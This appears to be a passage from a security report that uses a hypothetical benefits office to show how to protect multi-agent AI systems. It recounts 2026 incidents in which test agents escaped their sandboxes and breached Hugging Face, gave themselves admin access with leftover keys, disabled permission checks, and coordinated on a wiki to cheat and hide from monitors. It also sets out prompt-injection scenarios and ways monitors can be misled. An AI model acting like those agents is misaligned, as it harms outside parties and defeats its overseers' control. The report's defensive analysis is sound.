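Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

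In one of these cases, which Fortune also reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a police website in Philadelphia that collects tips on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". This is the only one of the incidents in which an agent put false information into a channel that a public authority has to keep open. The known harm is slight, and no other agent is known to have been involved. If an office used an intake agent to turn every submission into a case file, the same text could reach an official record.

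### Agents that affected one another

The two clearest cases of agents influencing one another did not involve government systems. The more damaging one was a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered customer accounts at two other services. On 19 July, agents got into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets.

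*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face over several days through an unauthorized shared message board. They made the board out of an internal file service and used it to build on each other's discoveries. Agents could also benefit from the activity of earlier agents without exchanging messages. In a separate test on 19 July, an agent found security keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to give itself administrator access.

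Interaction therefore contributed to the breach, but OpenAI's report also identifies other causes. One unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for results they reached by exploiting flaws in their environment, which can make such behaviour more likely. The incident alone cannot show whether the most capable agent would have succeeded without the board. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests with and without the board, much as Malla and Siby gave the same web tasks to one agent and to a group.

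OpenAI had early warnings. A team there noticed the message board about a month before a security alert led staff to it again on 27 June. The staff on duty then decided that the tests could continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the core of the attack from 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, and only afterwards learned that its own agents were responsible.

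The other case took place on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI agents working on timed web research tasks began to use it as a message board, where they left one another answers and tips for cheating and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator deleted pages, agents made backup copies and posted directions to them.

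Published counts of this activity range from about 13,000 to 17,000, largely because they measure different things. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives about 13,000 edits for the busiest week, which began on 16 June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives more than 15,000 edits by agents over the whole episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts found on the wiki. The largest figure may include edits by people, such as the moderator, or may be a fuller count. Nolan puts the duration at roughly two months, while the edits to DseWiki in Willison's timeline run from 24 May to 2 July, after test edits on another wiki on 11 May.

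The agents defaced a little-used website and made OpenAI's tests less reliable, because an agent that copies an answer gets credit for research it has not done. The incident consisted entirely of interaction between agents. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective published the evidence in September, and unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already reported, and that AI developers had no clear standard for such disclosures.

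The test designers had not planned for the wiki or the file service to link agents. Shared case notes or an open forum could create similar unplanned links in a public office. The agents on the wiki had timed tasks, and shared answers helped with them. An agent that processes rent claims would have less use for other agents' answers, although a daily target for closed cases might encourage similar shortcuts.

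### How long the incidents went unnoticed

| Incident | Activity began | First noticed | Made public | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | 25 July | 28 July, by AISI's security team | Early August | AISI |
| Hugging Face breach | 8 July, after warning signs from May | Message board noticed in May, breach by 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| DseWiki | 24 May | 2 June, by a moderator | 4 September | Independent researchers and Reuters |
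| Department of Education | 17 June | No published date | 25 September | Transluce |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | About two months later | October | Anthropic |

The AISI case had the shortest delay between the start of the activity and an effective response. The longest delays occurred on other people's websites, where the owners saw odd traffic or vandalism but could not stop the agents causing it. The DseWiki moderator noticed the first posts after nine days, and the busiest week came two weeks later.

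Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says that summer's tests at OpenAI, AISI, Anthropic and Meta reached the outside world for different reasons, but blames a lack of monitoring in all of them. That is only partly true of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert and staff let the tests continue.

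### Why the cases do not give a rate

Estimating how often government agents fail requires knowing how many are running, how much work they do and how many of their failures become known. The American inventory counts AI uses, but many of these are not agents, and it does not record workload.

The failure rate that can be inferred from an absence of reports depends on how many failures become public. If no failure occurs in n independent deployments, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Suppose that all 1,818 uses that US agencies had deployed or piloted were agents, and that nobody had published a failure in any of them. The limit would be 0.17% per deployment if every failure became public, and 1.7% if only one in ten did. If agencies never published failures, the absence of reports would be no evidence about the rate.

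The publicly known incidents are probably not representative, because disclosure is selective. Outside researchers found the activity on DseWiki and at the Department of Education because the agents had left traces on the open web, in some cases with names or tags that pointed to OpenAI. If an agent entered the wrong bank account in a benefits file, the traces would be in a private database, and the claimant might be the first to notice. The public record therefore overrepresents conspicuous activity on public websites compared with errors in official records. It also overrepresents developers whose agents identify themselves.

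Legal duties to report are limited. Nolan found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. A report to a regulator may stay confidential, so it may not help a public authority decide whether to buy the same model.

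Published evidence about an incident may not be enough to show whether interaction caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators obtain activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. It distinguishes between causes in the system itself, such as training data, causes in the context, such as a prompt injection, and errors in how the agent understood its task. Cable and colleagues could investigate only from the outside. Wijk and colleagues worked inside OpenAI, but only for six days in total. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, in which leftover keys helped a later agent.

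Most of the agents in these incidents were being tested, and several of the tests encouraged behaviour that a government office would try to prevent. AISI removed safeguards and asked agents to hack. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking or web research. In a separate case that OpenAI described in August, the testing company Irregular gave a fictional target a name that matched a real website, and an agent attacked the real site because the test was connected to the internet by mistake. A benefits agent has a different task and narrower tools, and should have working safeguards. But unlike most of these agents, it has routine permission to change official records, so a smaller lapse could do more harm to the public.

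## Limiting what each agent can reach

An agency can limit the harm from such a lapse by restricting the agent's account, computer and messages. Ordinary software enforces these restrictions, so they still hold even if planted text misleads the model.

### Identity and permission

Least privilege depends on knowing which agent is acting. If all five agents in the benefits office share one account, the records system can't give the payment agent less access than the records agent, and anyone who steals the password gets the access of all five. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity and its own cryptographic key, and that the organisation keep a registry of agents and their roles. Other systems then refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. This keeps an outside program from posing as the payment agent, but it doesn't stop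 the real payment agent from paying into the wrong account.

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, should also expire quickly. A token that works for only one claim and expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. The leftover keys that gave an OpenAI agent administrator access in July might have failed if they had been short-lived. But an attacker who controls an agent while its token is valid can still use the token.

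Software should check permission before every action, because circumstances change after an agent starts. If the office closes a case at noon, the agent should lose access to it then, without waiting for a restart. It also matters whose permission the software checks. Goel discusses tokens that carry only the rights of the person the agent is working for, so that a junior clerk can't use a powerful agent to open files closed to clerks. This prevents one kind of confused deputy problem, but it would not have stopped the leak of social security numbers in Naik and colleagues' experiment, because the person asking had full privileges.

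An agent must also be unable to remove its own limits. The joint guidance would bar agents from changing their own privileges. It would also require an expiry time and a record of who granted what whenever one agent delegates access to another. Instructions to the model can't guarantee that agents will leave these limits in place. For example, in rare cases Mythos 5.1 turned off its subordinate agents' permission checks.

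### Isolation and approved tools

An isolated environment, or sandbox, keeps an agent from reaching files, networks and passwords that its task doesn't require. In one of Goel's tests, the agent accessed secrets in its environment in all ten runs. Removing the secrets beforehand was one of several simple measures that together made unsafe behaviour much rarer. A sandbox for the intake agent could hold the documents for a single claim, have no internet connection and be deleted afterwards, so that text planted in one claim couldn't reach another.

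The agent's output still leaves the sandbox, however, and may trigger a more privileged process. Goel describes a confined programming agent that can start an automated deployment, which runs with far broader privileges than the agent's own. A government office would have the same problem if a sandboxed agent could write to a folder that a nightly payment program reads.

The joint guidance also recommends a list of approved tools and versions. This prevents an agent from using a malicious tool with a familiar name, but the agent can still send the wrong file with an approved email tool.

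### Fixed fields in place of free text

In a structured handoff, one agent passes another a form with fixed fields. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* describes a design that allows only four kinds of value to pass from an agent that reads untrusted text to an agent that acts: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list written in advance. None of these can hold an instruction. The design also caps the length of lists, since an attacker could otherwise encode a sentence as a long series of numbers.

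One of their three test systems was a shopping agent. A reading agent scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is, and the buying agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. A command planted in a review therefore cannot reach the buying agent. Attack success fell to zero in all three systems, but the researchers excluded misleading content from the threat they studied, and someone who posts enough fake reviews can still move the median.

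A form protects much less if it has a free-text field. The form in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* included a summary of the email's body, and planted content got into 63.7% of the summaries. None of it triggered an attack, but the test included no attacks written to survive summarising.

Some information, such as a letter explaining a gap in someone's earnings, doesn't fit a form. The reading agent can store the letter under a label, and the acting agent passes the label along without seeing the letter, which a clerk can open. The acting agent can't use the letter in a decision, so the office loses some of the benefit that made a language model attractive.

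### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this separation inside a single agent. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the documents, and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and returns values such as names or amounts. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the agency's policies.

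Suppose a clerk asks such an agent to enter the rent from a tenancy agreement into a claim. The program has three steps: open the agreement, extract the rent, and write it to the claim. A request to email the file, planted in the agreement, can't add a fourth step because the planning model never reads the agreement. Planted text can still change the rent that the agent extracts, so a policy might block the use of any amount that came from an uploaded document.

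Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, use software to check the whole program before its first step runs. A rule can forbid, for example, any path through the program that leads to a payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. If the software finds such a path, it reports it, and the planning model can try again before any tool has changed a record. The check is conservative about loops, so it also rejects some safe programs.

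Someone has to write the policies that CaMeL and similar systems enforce, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the systems' guarantees cover only what these predefined rules specify. If nobody has marked addresses as private, the interpreter will let the agent disclose them.

The tracking can also have gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL updates a value's record only when a step runs. If a program starts with the note "no debts" and changes it only for people who have debts, an unchanged note stays marked as public even though it reveals private information about the person's debts. They built an agent, RANDORI, on a small programming language and used a proof checker to verify that its tracking has no such gaps.

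### When one protected agent instructs another

Several agents that each run CaMeL can still be unsafe together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a lead agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data. The lead agent then put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats the lead agent's messages as user requests. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted text in the summary and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

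The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything in it that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data that doesn't reach the receiving agent's planning model. Each value travels with a record of its origin.

Applying CaMeL to each agent separately stops some attacks that cross several agents. When Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK personnel system this way, the attack failed in all five trials, because planted text could no longer make the database agent query the private table.

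### Approval for one exact request

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes and puts the controls outside the agent. When the agent opens an invoice, a gateway keeps the original and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. The agent can propose sending the invoice to an approver. A policy program then approves that exact request, including the recipient and the version of the document, and a separate program checks the approval before it fetches the invoice and sends it. If anyone changes the recipient between approval and sending, the approval is void.

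The reference numbers and the approval step protect different things. In a small comparison, Ma and Schmid removed the reference numbers but kept the approval step, and private data appeared in messages between agents in about a fifth of attacked runs. It appeared in none of the attacked runs with the reference numbers in place. Approval happens only when data is about to leave the system, so it can't stop agents from sharing private data with each other before then.

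### What the tests found

Most of these tests use AgentDojo or a version of it adapted for several agents. AgentDojo is a public set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions.

| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, with GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% without it, 0.6% with it | 70.1% without it, 60.8% with it |
| Multi-CaMeL, average of five models | 12.9% without it, none with it | About 25 percentage points fewer, on a separate industrial test |
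| CaMeL with policies, banking tasks | None | 37.5%, about half the rate without policies |
| RANDORI, banking tasks | 2 of 1,296 runs | About twice the rate of CaMeL with policies |

The average for multi-CaMeL combines models that differ widely. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of the attacks, Fable 5 followed 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 followed none, so the measured gain for the newer models is small. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and in public competitions attackers have beaten every model they tried. The design is more useful as a safeguard against attacks that nobody has written yet.

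The loss of usefulness is easier to measure. It was about 14 points for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, compared with 25 on average, and most of it came from CaMeL itself and little from the protected handoffs. Tasks failed mainly because the planning model must fix its program before it sees any data. An agent that finds a document missing can't add a step to ask for it. In several runs, a subordinate agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued. In a benefits office, a measure against attackers could therefore make records less accurate, for example by putting the wrong month's earnings in a claim.

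Strict policies reduce an agent's usefulness further. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policies made many banking tasks impossible. RANDORI avoids much of this loss because its program can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable. Both successful attacks used that option. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Blocking the attack would have meant refusing the task. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same kind of case and excluded it from the threats their system addresses, but benefits offices routinely handle similar tasks.

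These designs also use more computing. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task used 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL as without it. The increase depends on the design. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version that planned once used 1.9 times as much text as an unprotected agent, while one that called the planning model again at every step used 29.6 times as much. SecureClaw's basic policy check takes about 15 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

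Willison quotes a 2025 paper on design patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A general assistant needs that ability, but an office that pays rent support follows the same procedure for every claim, and its staff can write down most of the steps in advance.

### The benefits office rebuilt

Once the steps are fixed, much of the office's work no longer needs agents. Ordinary programs can look up records, apply benefit rules to numbers and order payments, and they can't take instructions from a letter. The rebuilt office uses language models only to read documents and draft letters.

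| Part | What does the work | Can read | Can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Language model in a sandbox, new for each claim | The documents for one claim | Fixed fields: rent, number of children, date employment ended, "needs a clerk" |
| Records | Ordinary program | That claimant's record and earnings | Earnings, and a new bank account marked as unconfirmed |
| Eligibility | Ordinary program | The fields, the record, the benefit rules | The decision and the amount |
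| Payment | Ordinary program | The decision, the amount, the confirmed account | Payment orders |
| Correspondence | Language model without tools | The decision and coded reasons | A draft, which a program sends to the address on record |

Each part of the system has its own identity and a short-lived token that covers only one claim. Software attaches the claim number, so the intake model has no control over whose record it affects. The system takes the bank details from a form the claimant completes after signing in, and the office confirms them by post before paying.

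Suppose the violent husband from the earlier examples applies for rent support and uploads a tenancy agreement with planted text. The text gives his rent as 9,000, names his wife's claim, and contains a request for the office to redirect her payments to his account and send him her file. Suppose also that in the original office, as on many old systems, any account that can open one file can open all of them.

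In the original office, the intake agent may copy all this into its summary. The records agent then changes the wife's bank account details, the payment agent sends her money to him, and the correspondence agent emails him her file, which includes her new address. This is the worst case, because every agent along the way has to accept the text, and a strong model would often refuse.

In the rebuilt office, the same text may mislead the intake model just as badly, but the form has no field for another person's claim, a bank account or a message. The model can still enter a rent of 9,000, but if the form's limit is 2,000, the program rejects the figure and passes the claim to a clerk.

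| The attacker can | Original office | Rebuilt office |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Any claimant's case file | His own documents and the letter about his own claim |
| Change | Any claimant's address and bank account, and through them payments | The fields of his own claim, within set limits |
| Send | Emails from the office to any address, with other people's files attached | The usual decision letter, to the address on his record |

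Restricting access doesn't stop a claimant from claiming a rent of 1,900 when he pays 900. A well-forged rental agreement might fool a clerk too, so the office needs evidence that the claimant didn't write, such as confirmation from the landlord. It also needs a limit on uploads, because he could upload thousands of documents to slow the service down. Honest claimants with unusual circumstances will wait longer, because more of their cases go to a clerk.

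Nobody has tested this arrangement. In the closest test, SecureClaw's four remaining failures out of 629 were similar. The policy allowed the type of action, but the agent applied it to the wrong person or object.

### Old systems and other agencies

A register that gives each account access to everything can't enforce a token for one claim. The agency can put a gateway in front of the register without changing the register itself. The gateway is the only program that holds the register's password, and it offers a few narrow operations, such as "return this claimant's earnings for March". But it becomes the most valuable target in the office, and it protects nothing if an agent has another way into the register. Ma and Schmid warn of false assurance in this situation, and advise organisations to keep an inventory of every interface through which software can act on the outside world. Compiling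 that inventory may be the hardest part of the job for a register that staff have extended over decades. If the agency can't build a reliable gateway, it can allow only staff to use the register.

The benefits office can't issue credentials or choose tools for an agent that belongs to the tax authority. Multi-CaMeL doesn't solve this, because it works only for agents in a hierarchy under one lead agent, with the same interpreter rules at each handoff. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave exchanges between equals to future work.

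The office can still control its own side by treating everything from the tax authority's agent as untrusted data, accepting only an income figure and a date, and answering only a fixed set of questions about a claimant. The same rules work for a citizen's AI assistant, which the office should trust no more than an uploaded letter. These rules keep outside agents from giving orders, but they can't verify the income figure or control what the tax authority does with the data it receives. Reid and colleagues argue that the two bodies need a shared agreement for that.

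## Monitoring, human approval and response to incidents

Access limits do not prevent all misuse, such as an overstated rent within the permitted range or the wrong file sent with an approved email tool. To catch such misuse, an office has to monitor what agents do with the access they are given. Monitoring sometimes stops an action before it takes effect, and sometimes only helps staff work out later what went wrong.

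### What to watch and how

| What the office watches | Warning sign in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | The intake agent's summary contains a request to the payment agent |
| Tool calls | The records agent opens 400 claimants' files in an hour |
| Data flows | One claimant's address appears in a letter to another |
| Changes of privilege | An agent gains access to payments, and no official has approved it |

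A log of tool calls shows that an agent opened a file, but not where the contents went. Software has to follow the data by comparing what enters and leaves each agent, or by labeling every value with its origin, as CaMeL does.

Fixed rules are the simplest check. A rule might block any letter containing an address that isn't on the recipient's record. Such rules need few resources and planted text can't override them, but they catch only problems someone anticipated.

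Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour. If the records agent usually opens 300 files a day, opening 3,000 would trigger an alarm. But a new benefit can triple the workload overnight, and a supplier's update can change the steps an agent takes to do the same job. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that the lack of a reliable baseline makes agents harder to secure. Even with a good baseline, anomaly detection would miss an attacker who changes a single bank account number, because the records agent changes account numbers every day.

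A second language model can assess the meaning of the messages. It might detect that a letter about rent also contains a request for someone else's file, which a count of opened files would not reveal. A person can do the same and also telephone the landlord, but only for a small share of cases.

Watching each agent separately isn't enough. In the earlier example of a leak, three agents each did their normal job, and a monitor would have to see all three steps to notice that the new address came from the letter. Reid and colleagues raise the further possibility that messages between agents could gradually change into forms people can't read. Even then, tool calls would probably stay readable, because databases and payment systems accept only defined commands.

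### Finding the cause in several logs

Suppose a woman reports that her rent support has stopped arriving. The payment log shows a valid order to the account on her record. The records log shows that the records agent changed that account in March, using a number from the case file. No log contains an error. The intake agent has since overwritten the case file, and the office has deleted the sandbox where the agent read her documents. Investigators can't tell whether the number came from her form, a misreading or a planted line of text.

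Deleting the sandbox protected the next claimant from anything planted in this claimant's documents, but the office should have saved the documents and the model's output first. It also needs a claim number that stays with the work through every handoff, synchronised clocks, and a record of which version of the file each agent read and whose permission it used. Running the agents again cannot replace these records, because a language model can produce a different answer from the same documents. If investigators need an entry from each of five logs, and each log independently has a 90% chance of containing it, they have only a 59% chance of recovering the whole chain of events.

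ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its account of the five countries' joint guidance that it is also hard to decide who is liable if nobody can establish the cause. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds in its summary, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, that an incomplete record of decisions, tool use and data access complicates audits and legal compliance.

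OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rewrote the logging rules for US federal agencies. It requires agencies to be able to combine logs from several sources and map an attack. The rules cover systems that other parties run on an agency's behalf, including AI agents bought as a service. They don't cover a claimant's own assistant, because it isn't run on the agency's behalf.

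The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, followed in August with a design for meeting these requirements. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the design separates two uses of logs: spotting suspicious activity almost as it happens, and reconstructing a compromise later. A log can be inadequate for both if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries. CISA also warns agencies not to keep their only lasting copy of a log in their analysis software, because processing can remove detail.

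The federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. That may be too short for a benefits office, where a wrong entry can affect payments for years. The office could keep a record of where each entry came from for as long as it keeps the entry.

Agencies have struggled to meet simpler requirements. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that GAO found 20 of 23 agencies had missed an August 2023 deadline for an earlier logging standard. Agencies told GAO that staff shortages and technical problems with logging were among the obstacles to preparing for incidents.

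### The arithmetic of alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large network of government agents takes one million actions a day, of which ten are malicious. Suppose also that the monitor detects 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. Each day it would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 84 staff hours a day, which would require more than ten people working eight-hour shifts.

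If a share p of actions is malicious, and the monitor flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest, the chance that an alarm is true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). In this example it is about 1%. Detecting every malicious action would hardly change that, because the false alarms come from the 999,990 legitimate actions. For half the alarms to be true, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

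Staff can check fewer alarms if actions are ranked by how much harm they could do. Suppose that 20,000 of the million actions could do serious harm because they pay money, change a bank account, send data out or grant access, and that these include eight of the ten malicious actions. Staff would then check only alarms about these 20,000 actions.

| What staff check | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Staff hours a day | Share of alarms that are true |
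|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on all actions, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 1,000 | 9.9 | 84 | 1% |
| Alarms on all actions, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 100 | 9.9 | 9 | 9% |
| Alarms on the 20,000 consequential actions, 0.1% rate | 20 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 28% |
| Alarms on the 20,000 consequential actions, 1% rate | 200 | 7.9 | 17 | 4% |

With the ranking and a 0.1% rate, staff could spend a full hour on every alarm and still need only a third of the original time. The last row covers the case where consequential actions are also harder to judge, as they may be, since even a legitimate change of bank account often looks odd.

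Ranking leaves two malicious actions a day that nobody checks promptly. Staff can review samples of the lower-ranked actions later, and fixed rules can still block some of them. The ranking also has to depend on what happens after each action. Opening a file does little harm until another agent mails it out, so an action should rank higher when its result will be used in an outgoing letter than when the case stays inside the office.

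An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. Someone who uploads 5,000 strange documents that each trigger an alarm creates more than 400 hours of checking and may hide a real attack among them. Grouping alarms by claimant would give staff one case to investigate instead of 5,000.

### What tests show about detection

The 99% and 0.1% are invented. The multi-agent experiments described earlier mostly counted successful attacks and completed tasks, which correspond only roughly to detection and false-alarm rates. In the SecureClaw test, for example, the controls prevented about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but agents completed about 13% fewer ordinary tasks. If a typical task took 20 actions and each lost task failed because of a mistaken refusal, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.7% per action, or about 7,000 false alarms a day for a system that takes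 a million actions a day.

The closest figures on models that check other models' work come from Wang and Mannby's trials with a forged archive. Nearly half of the cheaper model's reports left out a warning sign that Opus 5 always noted when it read the files itself, so a monitor needs the original documents. Opus 5 also sometimes accepted the forgery despite a warning, so an office that wants a warning to stop a payment should have software hold the payment until someone resolves the warning. Wang and Mannby did not test a dedicated monitor, and their trials don't provide a false-alarm rate to compare with the detection figures.

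An agency can measure its monitor by running known attacks through a test copy of the system. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300 independent attacks, the agency can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. Showing a false alarm rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 legitimate actions without a false alarm, and a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000. The detection result would provide little evidence of how well the monitor catches new attacks written by someone who has studied it.

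### Protecting the monitor

A monitoring model has to read the text that may have misled the agent, so the same text can mislead the monitor. AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* demonstrates an attack that turns popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their users during defensive work. Ordinary persuasion can also mislead a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI tools they used to review the Hugging Face breach were easily swayed by the agents' own reasoning.

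The monitor is also a confidentiality risk because it reads every agent's work. The benefits office may have limited the intake agent to one claim at a time, then sent the full text of every claim to a monitoring model. Anyone who gained control of that model could get more information from it than from any one of the five agents.

Access limits like those that protect the agents can also protect the monitor. It can run separately, on a different model, with no tools and no internet connection. It can examine one claim at a time and return only a fixed code, such as "possible request for another person's file". Planted text could still make the monitor return the wrong code, but couldn't make it email a file. Where names and addresses don't matter to the check, software can replace them with reference numbers first.

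A separate program should write the logs, and agents and monitors should be unable to alter or delete entries. The security blogger jcmunera reports that the joint guidance recommends keeping agents in areas without write access to logs and quarantining any request to delete them. Zorz reports that CISA's design treats AI output as derived data, which agencies should keep linked to the original record so that someone can challenge it. If a monitoring model summarises a suspicious claim, the investigator should be able to open the claim itself.

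Conventional software can check the most consequential actions in a way that hostile text can't influence. An example is the rebuilt office's rule of paying only into a confirmed account.

AI developers increasingly rely on AI monitors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models during tests because of the volume of data. A benefits office with narrow tasks should find it easier to write fixed rules than a company testing agents that can attempt almost anything.

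### When a person has to approve

The five countries' joint guidance calls for a person to approve high-impact actions. CyberScoop notes that the system's designers must decide which actions those are. If the agent made that decision, an attacker could get it to classify a change of bank account as routine and so avoid human approval.

The reviewer's attention limits how well human approval works. Suppose three clerks review 300 changes of bank account a day between them, at two minutes each, and one change in 3,000 is fraudulent. The work takes ten hours a day, and each clerk sees a fraudulent change about once in 30 working days. After approving thousands of honest requests, a clerk has little reason to expect the next one to be different. If requests arrive faster than clerks can read them, either the backlog grows or the clerks approve requests more quickly. The failures Reid and colleagues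 examine include oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

The information the clerk sees matters as much as the time they have to review it. If the screen shows only "Rent: 900 a month. Approve?", the clerk, like the eligibility agent, cannot check the figure. The screen should show the relevant page of the tenancy agreement and the old and new figures. Software should also record the approval for that exact request, as SecureClaw does, so that no agent has to rely on another agent's report that a supervisor has agreed.

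The incidents of 2026 offer mixed evidence about human judgement. When an agent used invented identities to pressure the open-source maintainer to accept its code, the maintainer refused. OpenAI staff looked into an alert about the agents' message board and let the tests continue. The staff may have found the activity less alarming because it took place inside their own tests, whereas the maintainer was judging a contribution from strangers. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a tired clerk would approve a false request.

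An office could measure how often its clerks catch false requests by mixing known false ones with real ones, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If clerks caught 90 of 100, the true rate would probably lie within about six percentage points of 90%. The office would have to keep the test requests out of the payment system and repeat the test as the clerks' workload changed.

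### Stopping an action or discovering it later

A monitor can prevent harm only if it finishes its check before the action takes effect, or if someone can still undo the action. The benefits office can hold payment orders until evening and check them during the day. It can restore an overwritten record from an earlier version, although it then has to find every decision that relied on the false version. But if it emails a woman's new address to her violent husband, it cannot make the address secret again. The office therefore needs to check outgoing messages before it sends them, even if that delays them.

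Attacks that take several steps give the office more chances to detect them. If an attack takes four actions, of which only the last does lasting harm, and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, the chance of an alarm before the last action is 87.5%. But agents may complete all four in a few seconds, and a clerk needs minutes to read an alarm. At that speed, only software can intervene in time. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA recently published advice on responding faster to intrusions by AI agents.

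Automatic stops reduce availability. If each of the 1,000 false alarms paused a whole agent for five minutes, the network would lose about 83 hours of agents' work a day. Pausing only the affected claim would delay 1,000 claims by five minutes each, which few claimants would notice. If a compromise is confirmed, staff also have to cancel the agent's credentials and hold the messages it has already sent, because other agents may still act on those messages after it has stopped.

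In AISI's hacking exercise, the alarm allowed staff to prevent further actions, but agents had already approached real people and organisations. Some errors raise no alarm. A false rent of 1,900 looks like thousands of genuine ones, and the office may discover it only when an auditor compares a sample of claims with landlords' records. With good logs, staff could then trace how the figure entered the file and which payments depended on it.

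### The US practices for incidents involving agents

After agents escaped from several companies' tests over the summer, the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued a ten-point guide in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI. The guide is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The NSA (2026) goes further in its announcement and strongly encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices.

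| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

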